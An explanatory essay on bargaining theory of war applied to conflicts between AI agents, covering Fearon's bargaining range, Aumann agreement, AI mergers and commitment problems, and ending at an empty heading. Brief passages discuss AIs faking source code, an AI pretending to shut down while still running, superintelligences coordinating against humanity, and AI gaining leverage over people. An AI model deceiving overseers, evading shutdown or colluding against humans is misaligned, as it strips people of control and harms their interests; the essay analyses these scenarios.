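# Bargaining between agents who can foresee the outcome of a fight

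## The contest, the odds and the range of possible settlements

Two parties who want the same resources can fight over them or agree on how to divide them. Political scientists study this choice in wars, legal scholars in lawsuits, and AI researchers have begun to study it in software agents that act on their own to pursue goals. In each case, fighting uses up part of what the parties have, so both have a reason to seek an agreement first. Researchers still disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to prevent a fight when both sides can foresee how it would go.

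Two AI agents, A and B, might both want control of the same data centre, and either could attack the other's systems. Both predict that A would win six times out of ten and that the fighting would wreck a good part of the machines whoever won. They could instead give A about 60 percent of the computing time, give B the rest, and keep the machines. If nothing is wrong with that proposal, then conflict between capable agents is a kind of mistake, and better forecasting should prevent it.

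A contest is any costly struggle over resources, such as a war, a lawsuit or an attack by one AI system on another. The odds are the probability, p, that side A wins if the two sides fight. A settlement is a division of the resources that both sides accept instead of fighting, and it need not be equal.

Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe an older approach that explained a war by identifying what the winner wanted, such as territory, status or an empire. But most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive cannot be the whole explanation. Since the mid-1990s, the standard theory has treated war as a failure of bargaining. A conflict of interest is still necessary, but scholars must now also explain why the two sides didn't agree to the war's likely outcome without fighting.

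### War as a costly lottery

The theory rests on two ideas from economics. The first is expected utility, the value of a gamble to someone when each possible result is weighted by its probability. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50 to a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average. A risk-averse agent would rather have a sure $50. The second idea is equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the usual version, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, each player looks for its best reply while treating the opponent's strategy as fixed (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*).

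Most later work builds on the model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Let the prize have size 1 and let x be A's share, so that B gets 1 − x. If the two sides fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A by fighting and B loses c_B. The expected value of fighting is therefore p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B.

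The costs are in units of the prize, so the same damage counts as a lower cost when the states value the prize more. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in Fearon's sense even if a war would do hardly any damage.

A risk-neutral A prefers a share x to fighting whenever x > p − c_A. B prefers the remainder whenever 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x < p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer every x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. Both costs are greater than zero, so p always lies inside this range and a settlement always exists. The range's width is c_A + c_B, the amount that fighting would waste, unless part of the interval falls below zero or above the whole prize.

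Risk aversion makes a settlement easier to reach. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and the whole prize is worth 1, a risk-averse agent values a sure share of p at p or more, so it has even less reason to gamble on a fight. Two risk-averse sides could agree on a settlement even if fighting did neither side any harm.

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, and both do better with any split that gives one person more than $30 and less than $70. The width of this range, $40, equals the total cost of the war.

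Nothing so far determines where in the range the two sides will settle. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could ask for nearly $70. Nash proposed a more even-handed rule, under which the sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Here the rule gives each side $50.

### Inefficiency in hindsight, and what it takes to use it

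Suppose the two people fight and A wins. A ends up with $80, the $100 prize minus the $20 spent on fighting, and B ends up $20 poorer. If B had handed over the $100 at the start, each would have been $20 better off. The same is true with the roles reversed if B wins. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have preferred the same result without the war. Fearon therefore calls war inefficient *ex post*, or in hindsight. This is true even when a side was right to expect to profit from the war, and whether the losses are small or ruinous. The only exception Fearon allows is a side that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

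Before the fight, though, nobody knows which result a deal should copy, and B has no reason to hand over $100 when it has an even chance of winning it. A deal is possible beforehand because a sure share close to p can replace the lottery. For this to work, Fearon needs three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side loves risk, and the prize can be divided.

The assumption about probability bears most directly on prediction. Fearon requires the two sides to understand that there is a single correct probability, but not to hold the same estimate of it. If their estimates are far enough apart, they may find no deal that both will accept. If each person in the $100 example feels certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both.

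Two sides can disagree somewhat about their chances of winning and still settle. Suppose A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own at r, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. If their estimates agreed, p and r would add up to 1. A deal that both would accept still exists as long as the sum exceeds 1 by less than c_A + c_B. For example, suppose the prize is $100 and fighting would cost each side $20. If both believe they have a 65 percent chance, each will accept $45 or more, so they can settle. If both believe they have a 75 percent chance, each wants at least $55 and the talks fail. The more destructive fighting is, the more optimism the two sides can have and still reach a deal.

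Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. On that view, two rational sides can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't.

The remaining assumptions seem mild, at least for states. A leader who loved risk would resemble a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that. He also points out that states can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues, which gives an all-or-nothing dispute many possible settlements. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Computing time and electricity are even easier to divide.

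### When one side is certain to win

Lake and Wan ask why, if one side will clearly win, the other doesn't capitulate at the outset and save both of them the cost of fighting. Raising A's chance of victory in the $100 example shows the model's answer.

| Chance that A wins | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 80% | $60 | $0 | $60 to $100 |
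| 100% | $80 | −$20 | $80 to $100 |

Raising an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent moves the whole range up by $30 without changing its width. In this sense, as Lake and Wan write, power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war. A strong agent facing a weak one has as much reason to settle as two equals do, but it settles on better terms.

When A is 100 percent certain to win, it can secure $80 by fighting and will accept no less, so B can get at most $20. That $20 is the cost B can inflict on A before losing, and it doesn't depend on B's needs or on any notion of a fair share. B would accept a settlement that gave it nothing, because if it fought it would lose everything and pay $20 on top. It would even hand over up to $20 of its other money to avoid the fight. Nash's rule, which gave each side half when the odds were even, now gives A the full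 $100, which leaves each side $20 better off than if they had fought. Good prediction on both sides does produce peace here, but B has to surrender most or all of the $100.

The model compares each deal only with war, so a deal that both sides prefer to fighting can still be very bad for one side by other standards. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes what a party gets if bargaining fails from what it would have had if the two parties had never met. Suppose B lived comfortably on half of the resources, worth $50, before A appeared, and now settles for $20 or less. The agreement wastes nothing and both sides prefer it to fighting, but B is at least $30 worse off than it was without A.

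Mohseni models bargaining between humanity and a population of AI systems. People have leverage if the AI depends on things they supply or if they can inflict losses on it. An AI that needs nothing from people and doesn't care about them would accept an agreement that leaves people better off than they were before AI only if the losses they can inflict, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, exceed the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. These losses correspond to B's $20. Mohseni expects the fraction to shrink as AI grows more capable, since a given loss matters less to an agent that can produce more. The argument assumes this and the model doesn't prove it, but if it's right, a guarantee of peace would be worth rather little to the weaker party.

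### Predicting the fight and predicting the other agent

So far "prediction" has meant outcome prediction, which is knowing the odds and costs of a fight. Choice prediction is knowing what the other agent will decide to do, including which offers it will refuse. People who argue about whether very intelligent agents would fight often conflate the two.

In the $100 example with even odds, A knows the odds and the costs perfectly, so it knows that B would do better to take $35 than to fight. But A can't tell from the odds and costs whether B will take it. B may have bound itself to turn down anything under $60, or its designers may have built it to refuse offers it considers insulting. Equally, A might know B well enough to foresee every refusal and still have no idea who would win a fight.

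Under complete information, both sides know the odds, the costs and each other's aims, and know that both know them. Both can therefore work out the range of acceptable splits, from $30 to $70, but neither can predict from this information which split the other will insist on.

A small literature covers agents who predict each other's choices without error. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) gives a clear definition, which it credits to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. If Mary picks strategy S, the others anticipated S, and if she had picked T instead, they would have anticipated T. Unlike in Nash's reasoning, Mary cannot hold everyone else's plans fixed while she considers her options, because their plans would have been different had she chosen differently. Fourny and colleagues define an equilibrium for such players, who know as much about the game as an all-knowing outside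 observer would, including how it will end.

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, studied simple games in which one player forecasts the other's move with some known accuracy and acts on the forecast. Of the 57 two-by-two games that have no outcome best for both players, they found eight in which a good enough forecaster brings about a cooperative outcome that would not be stable under ordinary equilibrium reasoning. In three of the eight, the other player has an uncooperative move that would normally leave it better off whatever the forecaster does. If the players' rankings of the outcomes, from 1 to 4, are used as their payoffs, that player gives up the move once the forecasts are right more than three-quarters of the time, because the forecaster will probably see it coming and respond to it.

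In other games, the ability to foresee the opponent's choice hurts the forecaster. The best known is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, the one who swerves loses face, and both crash if neither swerves. If B knows that A can foresee its choice, B should drive straight on, because A will foresee this and swerve. Brams and Kilgour call this a "paradox of omniscience". Brams had already found it in Chicken and five other games in a 1983 analysis, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*.

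Bargaining over the $100 is much like the game of Chicken. Suppose B can irrevocably commit itself to refusing anything below $69 and knows that A will foresee the refusal. A must then choose between $31 and a war worth $30 to it, so it takes the $31. The agents avoid a fight, but A, the better predictor, gets the worst deal it could rationally accept. If both agents had forecast the war perfectly but known nothing of each other's plans, A might have demanded $69 too.

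### How settlement can fail

Since a bargaining range exists under such broad conditions, anyone who expects rational agents to fight has to explain why they would fail to settle within it. Fearon defends two explanations. The first is that one side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight and can get better terms by bluffing about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to fighting but one would later gain by breaking it, as a side that expects to grow stronger might. Fearon grants that a truly indivisible prize could also cause a war, but finds this less convincing. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives a third explanation, miscoordination. It is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on artificial general intelligences,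 meaning AI systems about as broadly capable as people. In miscoordination, peaceful equilibria exist and neither of Fearon's obstacles prevents them, but the agents are unsure what the other will insist on and bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to divide. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI agents dealing with one another, also names inconsistent demands as a possible cause of conflict. In all of these explanations, both sides regret the fight. Clifton separately considers agents for whom fighting is no loss, because they want the other side to suffer or would rather punish it indefinitely than accept less than their preferred terms. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions of these preferences, and a taste for risk, narrow the range of settlements and so make every other kind of failure more dangerous.

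## The view that agents who agree on the odds will settle

In June 2017, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued in the comments on a post called *Self-modification as a game theory problem* about whether advanced AI systems would go to war with each other. One reader thought war was close to inevitable because an AI could fake the source code it shows another to prove what it wants, and more advanced AIs would be better at faking. Each would always suspect the other of cheating and would be safer if it destroyed the other.

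A second commenter didn't believe this and replied that war wastes resources. Two agents fight only if they disagree about the likely outcome, the commenter argued, in which case at least one of them has a false belief that harms it. The commenter wrote that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war", because they will agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion.

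Fearon showed that two sides who share an estimate of the odds always have some settlement available. The commenter makes the much stronger claim that agents who are rational enough will always reach one. Defending that claim requires explaining why such agents would come to share an estimate and how they would turn it into a deal.

### Strikes and wars as mistakes

The economist John Hicks had made a similar argument about strikes in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). A strike costs the employer profits and the workers wages. The longer the strike an employer expects, the higher the wage it will pay to avoid one. Workers will strike for longer to resist a very low wage than to close a small gap between the offer and what they want. Hicks drew these two relationships as curves, which cross at the highest wage a skilful union negotiator could get without a strike. If both sides knew both curves,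 they could settle at once, so Hicks blamed most strikes on faulty negotiation. He allowed that a union might sometimes strike just to keep its members in practice, since employers may stop fearing a union that never strikes.

Economists later named the puzzle the Hicks paradox. Suppose a theory can predict when a strike will happen and what wage will end it. The employer and the union can then use the theory to agree on that wage in advance and skip the strike, which makes the prediction false. Any theory of war that the two sides can use has the same problem.

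The historian Geoffrey Blainey applied the idea to war in *The Causes of War* (1973). In Blainey's account, wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength and end when they agree about it. Governments tend to be optimistic when they go to war, and in 1914 leaders on both sides expected to win quickly. Fighting is then a very destructive way to measure relative strength. The side that does badly lowers its estimate of its chances, and once the two estimates are close enough, both accept terms they could have accepted at the start. Agents who were good at predicting outcomes could learn their relative strength without fighting.

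Optimism before wars is weak evidence for Blainey's account on its own, because leaders may be just as optimistic in crises that end peacefully. A losing side may also give in because it has lost its army rather than because it has learned anything. But the account explains how wars that both sides regret could start, and it suggests that better forecasting would prevent some of them.

### Why rational agents might have to agree

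Harsanyi's argument that equally informed rational agents will agree on the odds depends on their priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. If two agents start with the same priors and see the same evidence, the rules of probability give both the same odds.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that agents with the same priors must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen different evidence.

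For example, suppose A and B both start out thinking that A has a 50 percent chance of winning a fight. A privately tests its weapons and gets a result that is twice as likely if A would win as if B would, so A raises its estimate to 67 percent. B runs a separate test and gets a result that is twice as likely if B would win, so B lowers its estimate of A's chances to 33 percent. They then tell each other their estimates. Each can infer from the other's estimate that the other's evidence is as strong as its own but points the opposite way, so both return to 50 percent without having shared their test results.

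This only works if both sides report honestly, and bargaining gives them reasons not to. It also requires shared priors, which two AIs trained by different companies on different data might not have. Being rational doesn't give an agent any particular prior. A large body of common evidence usually makes priors matter less, but two AIs may have little evidence about a kind of war that nobody has ever fought.

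When another reader raised the problem of priors, the LessWrong commenter answered with a trick the forum calls "probability as caring". An agent that thinks a coin has a 90 percent chance of landing heads makes the same choices as an agent that thinks the chance is 50 percent but cares nine times as much about what happens if it does. Two AIs could therefore adopt the same priors and express their disagreement as a difference in goals. The trick fails only for events that one AI considers impossible, and in those cases the commenter would let the other AI have everything.

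Other readers objected that this helps with choosing actions but not with forecasting what will happen. That seems right, because two AIs that both expect to win a war will still both expect to win after redescribing their beliefs this way. The redescription makes it easier to write down a joint plan for agents who disagree, but it doesn't show that rational agents will stop disagreeing.

### Substitutes for the fight

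The commenter also suggested several procedures that two AIs could use to avoid a war. One is for cases where one side has a secret advantage. Suppose A and B look evenly matched over a $100 prize and fighting would cost each of them $20, but A has found a flaw in B's defences that raises A's chance of winning to 95 percent. War is then worth $75 to A, but B still believes the odds are even and will let A have at most $70, so the talks fail. A could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but B would then repair it and the odds would go back to even.

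The commenter proposes that B commit itself first. The two agree on a way of checking A's claim, B binds itself to give A a larger share if the check succeeds, and A reveals the flaw only after that. If B has promised $90, A gets $90 instead of the $75 it expects from war. B keeps $10, whereas war would have cost it $15 on average. This is conditional disclosure, in which A reveals its private information only if B is already bound not to exploit it. B could bind itself by letting A watch it build a successor AI that visibly contains the promise. One reader replied that A gives something away just by telling B that a secret advantage exists, since B can start looking for it.

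The commenter then proposed a war in 1 percent of the universe, with both sides bound to accept its result for the other 99 percent. If the damage shrinks in proportion, the $40 that a full war would waste in the $100 example becomes 40 cents. But the whole prize now depends on the small war, so each side has a reason to commit everything it has, and the small war could destroy as much as the large one. The AIs would need binding limits on the forces each may use, and those limits would have to preserve the odds. A rule that lets each side bring a hundredth of its forces would be useless to a side whose strength is one very large weapon.

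Two sides can avoid all the damage of a war by simulating it. They agree on a simulation, enter each side's resources, run it and give the prize to the winner. If the simulation is accurate, it is a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the prize as a real war would.

A simulated war could also prevent a real one between agents who strongly disagree about the odds, which goes beyond what the commenter claimed. Two sides who each believe they have a 75 percent chance of winning the $100 can't agree on a division. But each expects $75 from a simulated war, $20 more than from a real one, because neither would have to pay for damage. Both should therefore accept the simulation if they trust it.

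But that trust is hard to get. Each side may be optimistic because it thinks it has something the simulation would leave out. The loser of a simulated war would also still have a real army and could use it. One reader in the discussion concluded that a neutral arbiter would need all of both sides' information, and that each side would need proof that the arbiter controlled all the relevant resources. In that reader's view, the two AIs would have to create a merged superintelligence just to begin bargaining.

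### Merging into one agent

Some writers think capable AIs would merge anyway. In a merger, also called a value handshake, two AI agents replace themselves with one successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. The companies can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each hides things from the other. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but means permanently having to manage people who have their own interests. Merged AIs wouldn't have this last problem, because the new AI would have no interests apart from the ones they gave it.

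In 2017 the LessWrong commenter described a merger in four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

The commenter thought that neither AI would have to prove it was rational or honest, because the two could design the process so that any departure from the plan would help the other side. A sceptical reader objected that, in the last step, one AI could pretend to shut down but keep running. The order of the steps partly answers this, since that AI would already have handed over its resources. The reader also said that almost every business deal they had seen involved some cheating, of a new kind each time.

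The two AIs also have to be sure that the successor will pursue the goals they agreed on. Dai expected this to be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running, because both sides can inspect the new one while they build it. The 2017 post, however, argues that trusting a successor as powerful and complex as the agent itself is as hard as trusting a rival. A companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, describes a toy program that accepts a successor only with a proof that the successor can't go wrong sooner than the program would.

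A merged agent can do better than a peace treaty that divides the territory. One AI might want as many paperclips as possible and the other as many thumbtacks, and some regions might have ores that suit one product better. After an even division, each AI would own some ore better suited to the other's product, and they would have to trade. A merged agent would use each ore for the product it suits best.

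Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge in this way into a single agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like one agent, and that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Yudkowsky has also written stories about dath ilan, an imaginary world whose people are far better at coordinating than people on Earth. They find war more puzzling than wicked, because they can't see how intelligent people could fail to notice that everyone would do better by signing an enforceable treaty and sharing what the war would have destroyed. Their reasoning assumes that the treaty can be enforced, which an author can stipulate in fiction.

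### How much weight each side's goals would get

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that measures how good it is for the agent. One reader objected that there is no way to combine two utility functions, and the reply was to use a weighted sum, with weights set by bargaining. The merged agent would then choose whatever maximises w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B, where U_A and U_B are the two utility functions and w is the weight on A's goals.

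Setting w to 0.6 because A would win a war 60 percent of the time can give a very different result from a 60–40 division. Suppose each AI's utility rises by the same amount with every extra dollar. The merged agent then gets 0.6 from each dollar spent on A's goals and 0.4 from each dollar spent on B's, so it spends all $100 on A's. No fixed weight makes it choose 60–40, because at a weight of one half it is indifferent between all divisions, and at any other weight one side gets everything. The AIs could fix this with a random draw at the start that gives A's goals full weight with probability 0.6 and B's goals full weight otherwise.

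The problem is milder if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If utility grows with the square root of an AI's share, a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69 percent of the resources, and a weight of about 0.55 gives it 60 percent. The two AIs also have to agree on units of utility first, because doubling A's utility function would double A's influence on the merged agent without changing what A wants.

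The weights would depend on the damage each side could do as well as on who would win. The LessWrong commenter gave the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and has a button that could destroy half of what the other side values. A merged agent would give paperclips more weight because of that button, even if nobody ever pressed it. Another reader worried that rewarding agents for being dangerous would give them a reason to arm themselves before they bargain.

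### Merging when the forecasts still differ

Two AIs might share everything they know and still make different forecasts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how a machine that they own together should then behave. Critch had in mind two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI system together or race to build their own. Critch looked for Pareto optimal policies, which are plans that can't be made better for one side without becoming worse for the other.

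In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. They disagree only about what color the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of red and a 10 percent chance of green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet between them, to an equal split, although they can't both be right about the sensors.

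No robot with fixed weights would behave this way. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever colour it sees. If her weight is higher she always gets all of it, and if it is lower Bob does. Critch proved that an efficient machine has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each side by using that side's own forecasts, and it must shift weight over time towards the side that predicts its observations better. After the machine has seen some observations o, the weights are in the ratio

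w_A × P_A(o) : w_B × P_B(o)

where w_A and w_B are the starting weights and P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities that each side gave to what the machine saw.

In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights, which become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob once the robot sees red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake. In 2008, Dai proposed averaging the two AIs' forecasts and, separately, their goals. A robot built that way would halve the cake, and Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27.

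The shift can be drastic. Suppose A gave a probability of 60 percent to each of ten things the machine observed, and B gave 40 percent. Each observation multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5, so all ten multiply it by about 58. If the two started out equal, A's goals now have 98 percent of the weight. Both sides agree to this beforehand because each expects to be the better forecaster, but the one that turns out to be wrong will wish it could get out of the agreement.

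Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes, and that this is common knowledge between them. By Aumann's theorem, agents in that position who still disagree must have started from different priors. Critch's result therefore covers the case that the argument from shared priors leaves out. If the two sides make all the same forecasts, the weights never change, and the machine uses the fixed weighted sum that Harsanyi proposed for groups.

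But an efficient plan can still be unacceptable to one side. A machine that served one nation and ignored the other would also be Pareto optimal, as Critch points out, and the second nation would never agree to build it. Critch's rule doesn't account for what each side could get on its own if the talks failed, which both sides would have a reason to exaggerate.

### What the argument assumes

The argument's first condition is that the two agents forecast the same outcome, or at least that their forecasts differ by less than the losses from fighting. If their forecasts differ by more, they need an observation or simulation whose result both will accept. Intelligence probably helps with this, but Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement only for agents who share priors and whose estimates are common knowledge.

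Agents who agree on the odds must also agree on how to pick one settlement out of many. Dividing resources in proportion to the odds is only one of the reasonable rules. Suppose A and B are competing for $100, A would win a fight 60 percent of the time, and fighting would cost A $10 and B $30. War is then worth $50 to A and $10 to B, so a settlement could give A anything from $50 to $90. Dividing the money according to the odds gives A $60, while splitting the savings from peace equally gives A $70. A will prefer the second rule and B the first, even though both know the odds perfectly. The commenter who said that rational agents never fight also said that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem, and that there had been almost no progress on it for a decade.

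Finally, the agents have to be able to make binding promises. The commenter counted this ability as part of being "sufficiently rational", and said that an idea of rationality that leads to predictable waste doesn't deserve the name. Under that definition, it follows almost automatically that the agents will settle, so the open question is whether real AI systems would be rational in this sense.

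Some of the proposals need binding promises much more than others do. In the earlier example of the costless lottery, A has a 60 percent chance of winning either the draw or a war, and a war costs each side $20. If A loses the draw and no one can hold it to the result, A does better by attacking, since war is worth $40 to it and keeping its word is worth nothing. A then gets the prize 84 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). B can foresee this and would rather fight now, because an immediate war is worth $20 to B and the lottery is worth only $8.

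A plain division is more stable, because if A already holds $60, breaking the agreement means giving up a sure $60 for a war worth $40. Corchón (2009) and a co-author similarly found that, in a model of two rational, fully informed countries that can't make binding agreements, one country could in many cases prevent a war by paying the other. Usually the richer country paid the poorer one, but the poorer one paid if the richer was good enough at fighting. Payments failed when the two countries' resources were very unequal or when war cost little. In the $100 example, the division holds without enforcement as long as the odds stay at 60 percent. But if the settlement makes A stronger, or if A is going to grow stronger anyway, B can't count on keeping its $40.

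## The view that shifting power can make a foreseen war rational

If A's odds of winning are about to rise, B knows that A will soon be able to demand more than any division they agree on today. Fearon showed that this can cause a war even under complete information. Both sides would prefer a lasting settlement, but war is the only equilibrium because the side that is growing stronger can't commit to not demanding more later. Political scientists call it a preventive war when a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

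The usual explanation of such wars is that the declining side fears an attack once its rival has grown strong. Fearon replies that war would still harm the rival then, and that a strong rival can get much of what it wants just by demanding it. In his account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. One example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it wouldn't have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

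### A war that both sides can foresee

Suppose A and B both want a data centre whose output is worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each values a period's output at 0.9 times that of the period before (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the data centre for good, but the war permanently cuts its output by 20 percent, leaving a stream worth 8. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and will have a 70 percent chance from the next period on. Both sides know all of this.

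If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and A can expect 2.4.

If B waits, the most A can give B in the first period is the whole output, which is worth 1. From then on A could get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting, so A won't settle for less, and B can have at most 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. That comes one period later, so it is worth 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.96 = 4.96 to B, so B attacks.

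A permanent division that gave B 65 percent of the output and A 35 percent would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, so both would do much better than in the war. But once A is strong, it can get 5.6 by fighting and only 3.5 by keeping to the division. It will demand more, and B will give in, because by then a war would be worth only 2.4 to B. B can foresee this, so it can't rely on A's promise to keep to the division unless something, such as a program both sides can inspect, would force A to keep it.

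Both sides judge the odds correctly. B attacks because it correctly foresees that A will grow stronger. If it hadn't foreseen this, it would have had no reason to refuse a division in line with today's odds. Fearon likewise argues, against Blainey, that a preventive war happens despite the two sides' agreement about their relative strength, and partly because of it.

### How large the shift has to be

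The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let V be the value of everything there is to divide, M_A and M_B what each side can secure by force now, M_A′ what A will be able to secure by force next period, and δ the discount factor. Bargaining is sure to fail if

δM_A′ − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B)

The left side measures how much A gains in strength. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what a war would destroy. In the example, A's gain is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so the condition holds. If A's chance of winning rose only to 40 percent, its gain would be 0.9 × 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.48, and the condition would fail.

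| A's odds from the next period on | What A can then secure by force | Most that B can get by waiting | What B gets by attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 | 7.12 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 5.68 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 4.96 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 3.52 | 5.6 |

B prefers war when A's future odds exceed about 61 percent. Below that level peace is possible, but Powell's condition doesn't guarantee it, because the figures for waiting are based on B getting everything the two sides save by not fighting.

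Fearon's own model makes the opposite assumption. In each period A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts or goes to war. Once A has grown strong, it demands so much that B is only just willing to accept. B therefore attacks in the first period whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is A's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance from the next period on, and c_B is what a war would cost B, paid once. With the odds from the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33 and the right side is only a hundredth of c_B. B attacks unless war would cost it at least 33, more than three times the value of the whole prize. Even if A's odds rose only to 40 percent, B would attack whenever war cost it less than 6.

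So a small shift can cause a war if the rising side will be able to dictate terms. In the version where war destroys 20 percent of the output and A's odds rise to 40 percent, if B expects to get only its war value of 4.8 later, waiting gives it 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, less than the 5.6 it gets by attacking. B needs about 16 percent of the later savings from peace to make waiting worthwhile, and it can't tell from the odds of winning whether it will get that share.

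B has a commitment problem too. If B could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept higher demands, A would gain no bargaining power from its growth, and B wouldn't need to attack now. But A knows that B will prefer to give in when the time comes.

### Speed, patience and destruction

A slower rise gives B more time to collect payments. Suppose A's odds climb by ten percentage points per period and reach 70 percent after four periods. A can give B all the output during the climb, worth 3.44 to B, and 44 percent of it afterwards, worth another 2.89. Waiting is now worth 6.33 to B, so B has no reason to attack.

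The more patient the two sides are, the more slowly power must shift for peace to be possible. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the whole prize is worth 100. B can get 56 by attacking at once but at most about 46 by waiting through the same four-period climb, so it attacks. The climb would have to take 24 periods for peace to be possible, compared with three at a discount factor of 0.9. Patience makes peace harder here because a temporary payment looks small next to a permanent loss of power, although patience usually helps cooperation by making agents care more about keeping a good relationship. An AI agent with goals that reach far into the future would be patient in this sense.

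For very patient agents who face a sudden shift, Powell's condition is that bargaining is sure to fail when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, the condition is met when A's chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys 5 percent, as in a quick takeover of another agent's servers, a rise of a little over 5 points is enough. If war destroys half the prize, no shift is large enough to meet the condition.

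Some historical evidence supports this mechanism, though rarely as the only cause of a war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. German leaders also seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes only that fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war.

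### When the settlement itself shifts the odds

Sometimes the disputed thing is a source of strength, so handing it over changes each side's odds in a later fight. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Computing power is similar, since an AI agent can use what it gets in one deal to become stronger before the next.

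This danger is smaller than it looks. Fearon later proved, in a model that Powell reviews, that the two sides never fight if small concessions change the odds only a little. The stronger side makes a series of small demands, and the other side is just willing to accept each one. War requires a concession that makes the odds jump, such as a mountain pass that makes whoever holds it much stronger. Powell found that how large the jump must be depends on who sets the terms. If the side demanding changes sets them, any jump can cause a war between very patient sides. If the other side sets them and war destroys 20 percent of the benefits, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. Two AI agents bargaining over computing power could usually avoid a jump because computing power comes in small units, unless some amount of it gave one of them a decisive new ability.

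First-strike advantages fit Powell's condition too, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first.

### Britain in 1939

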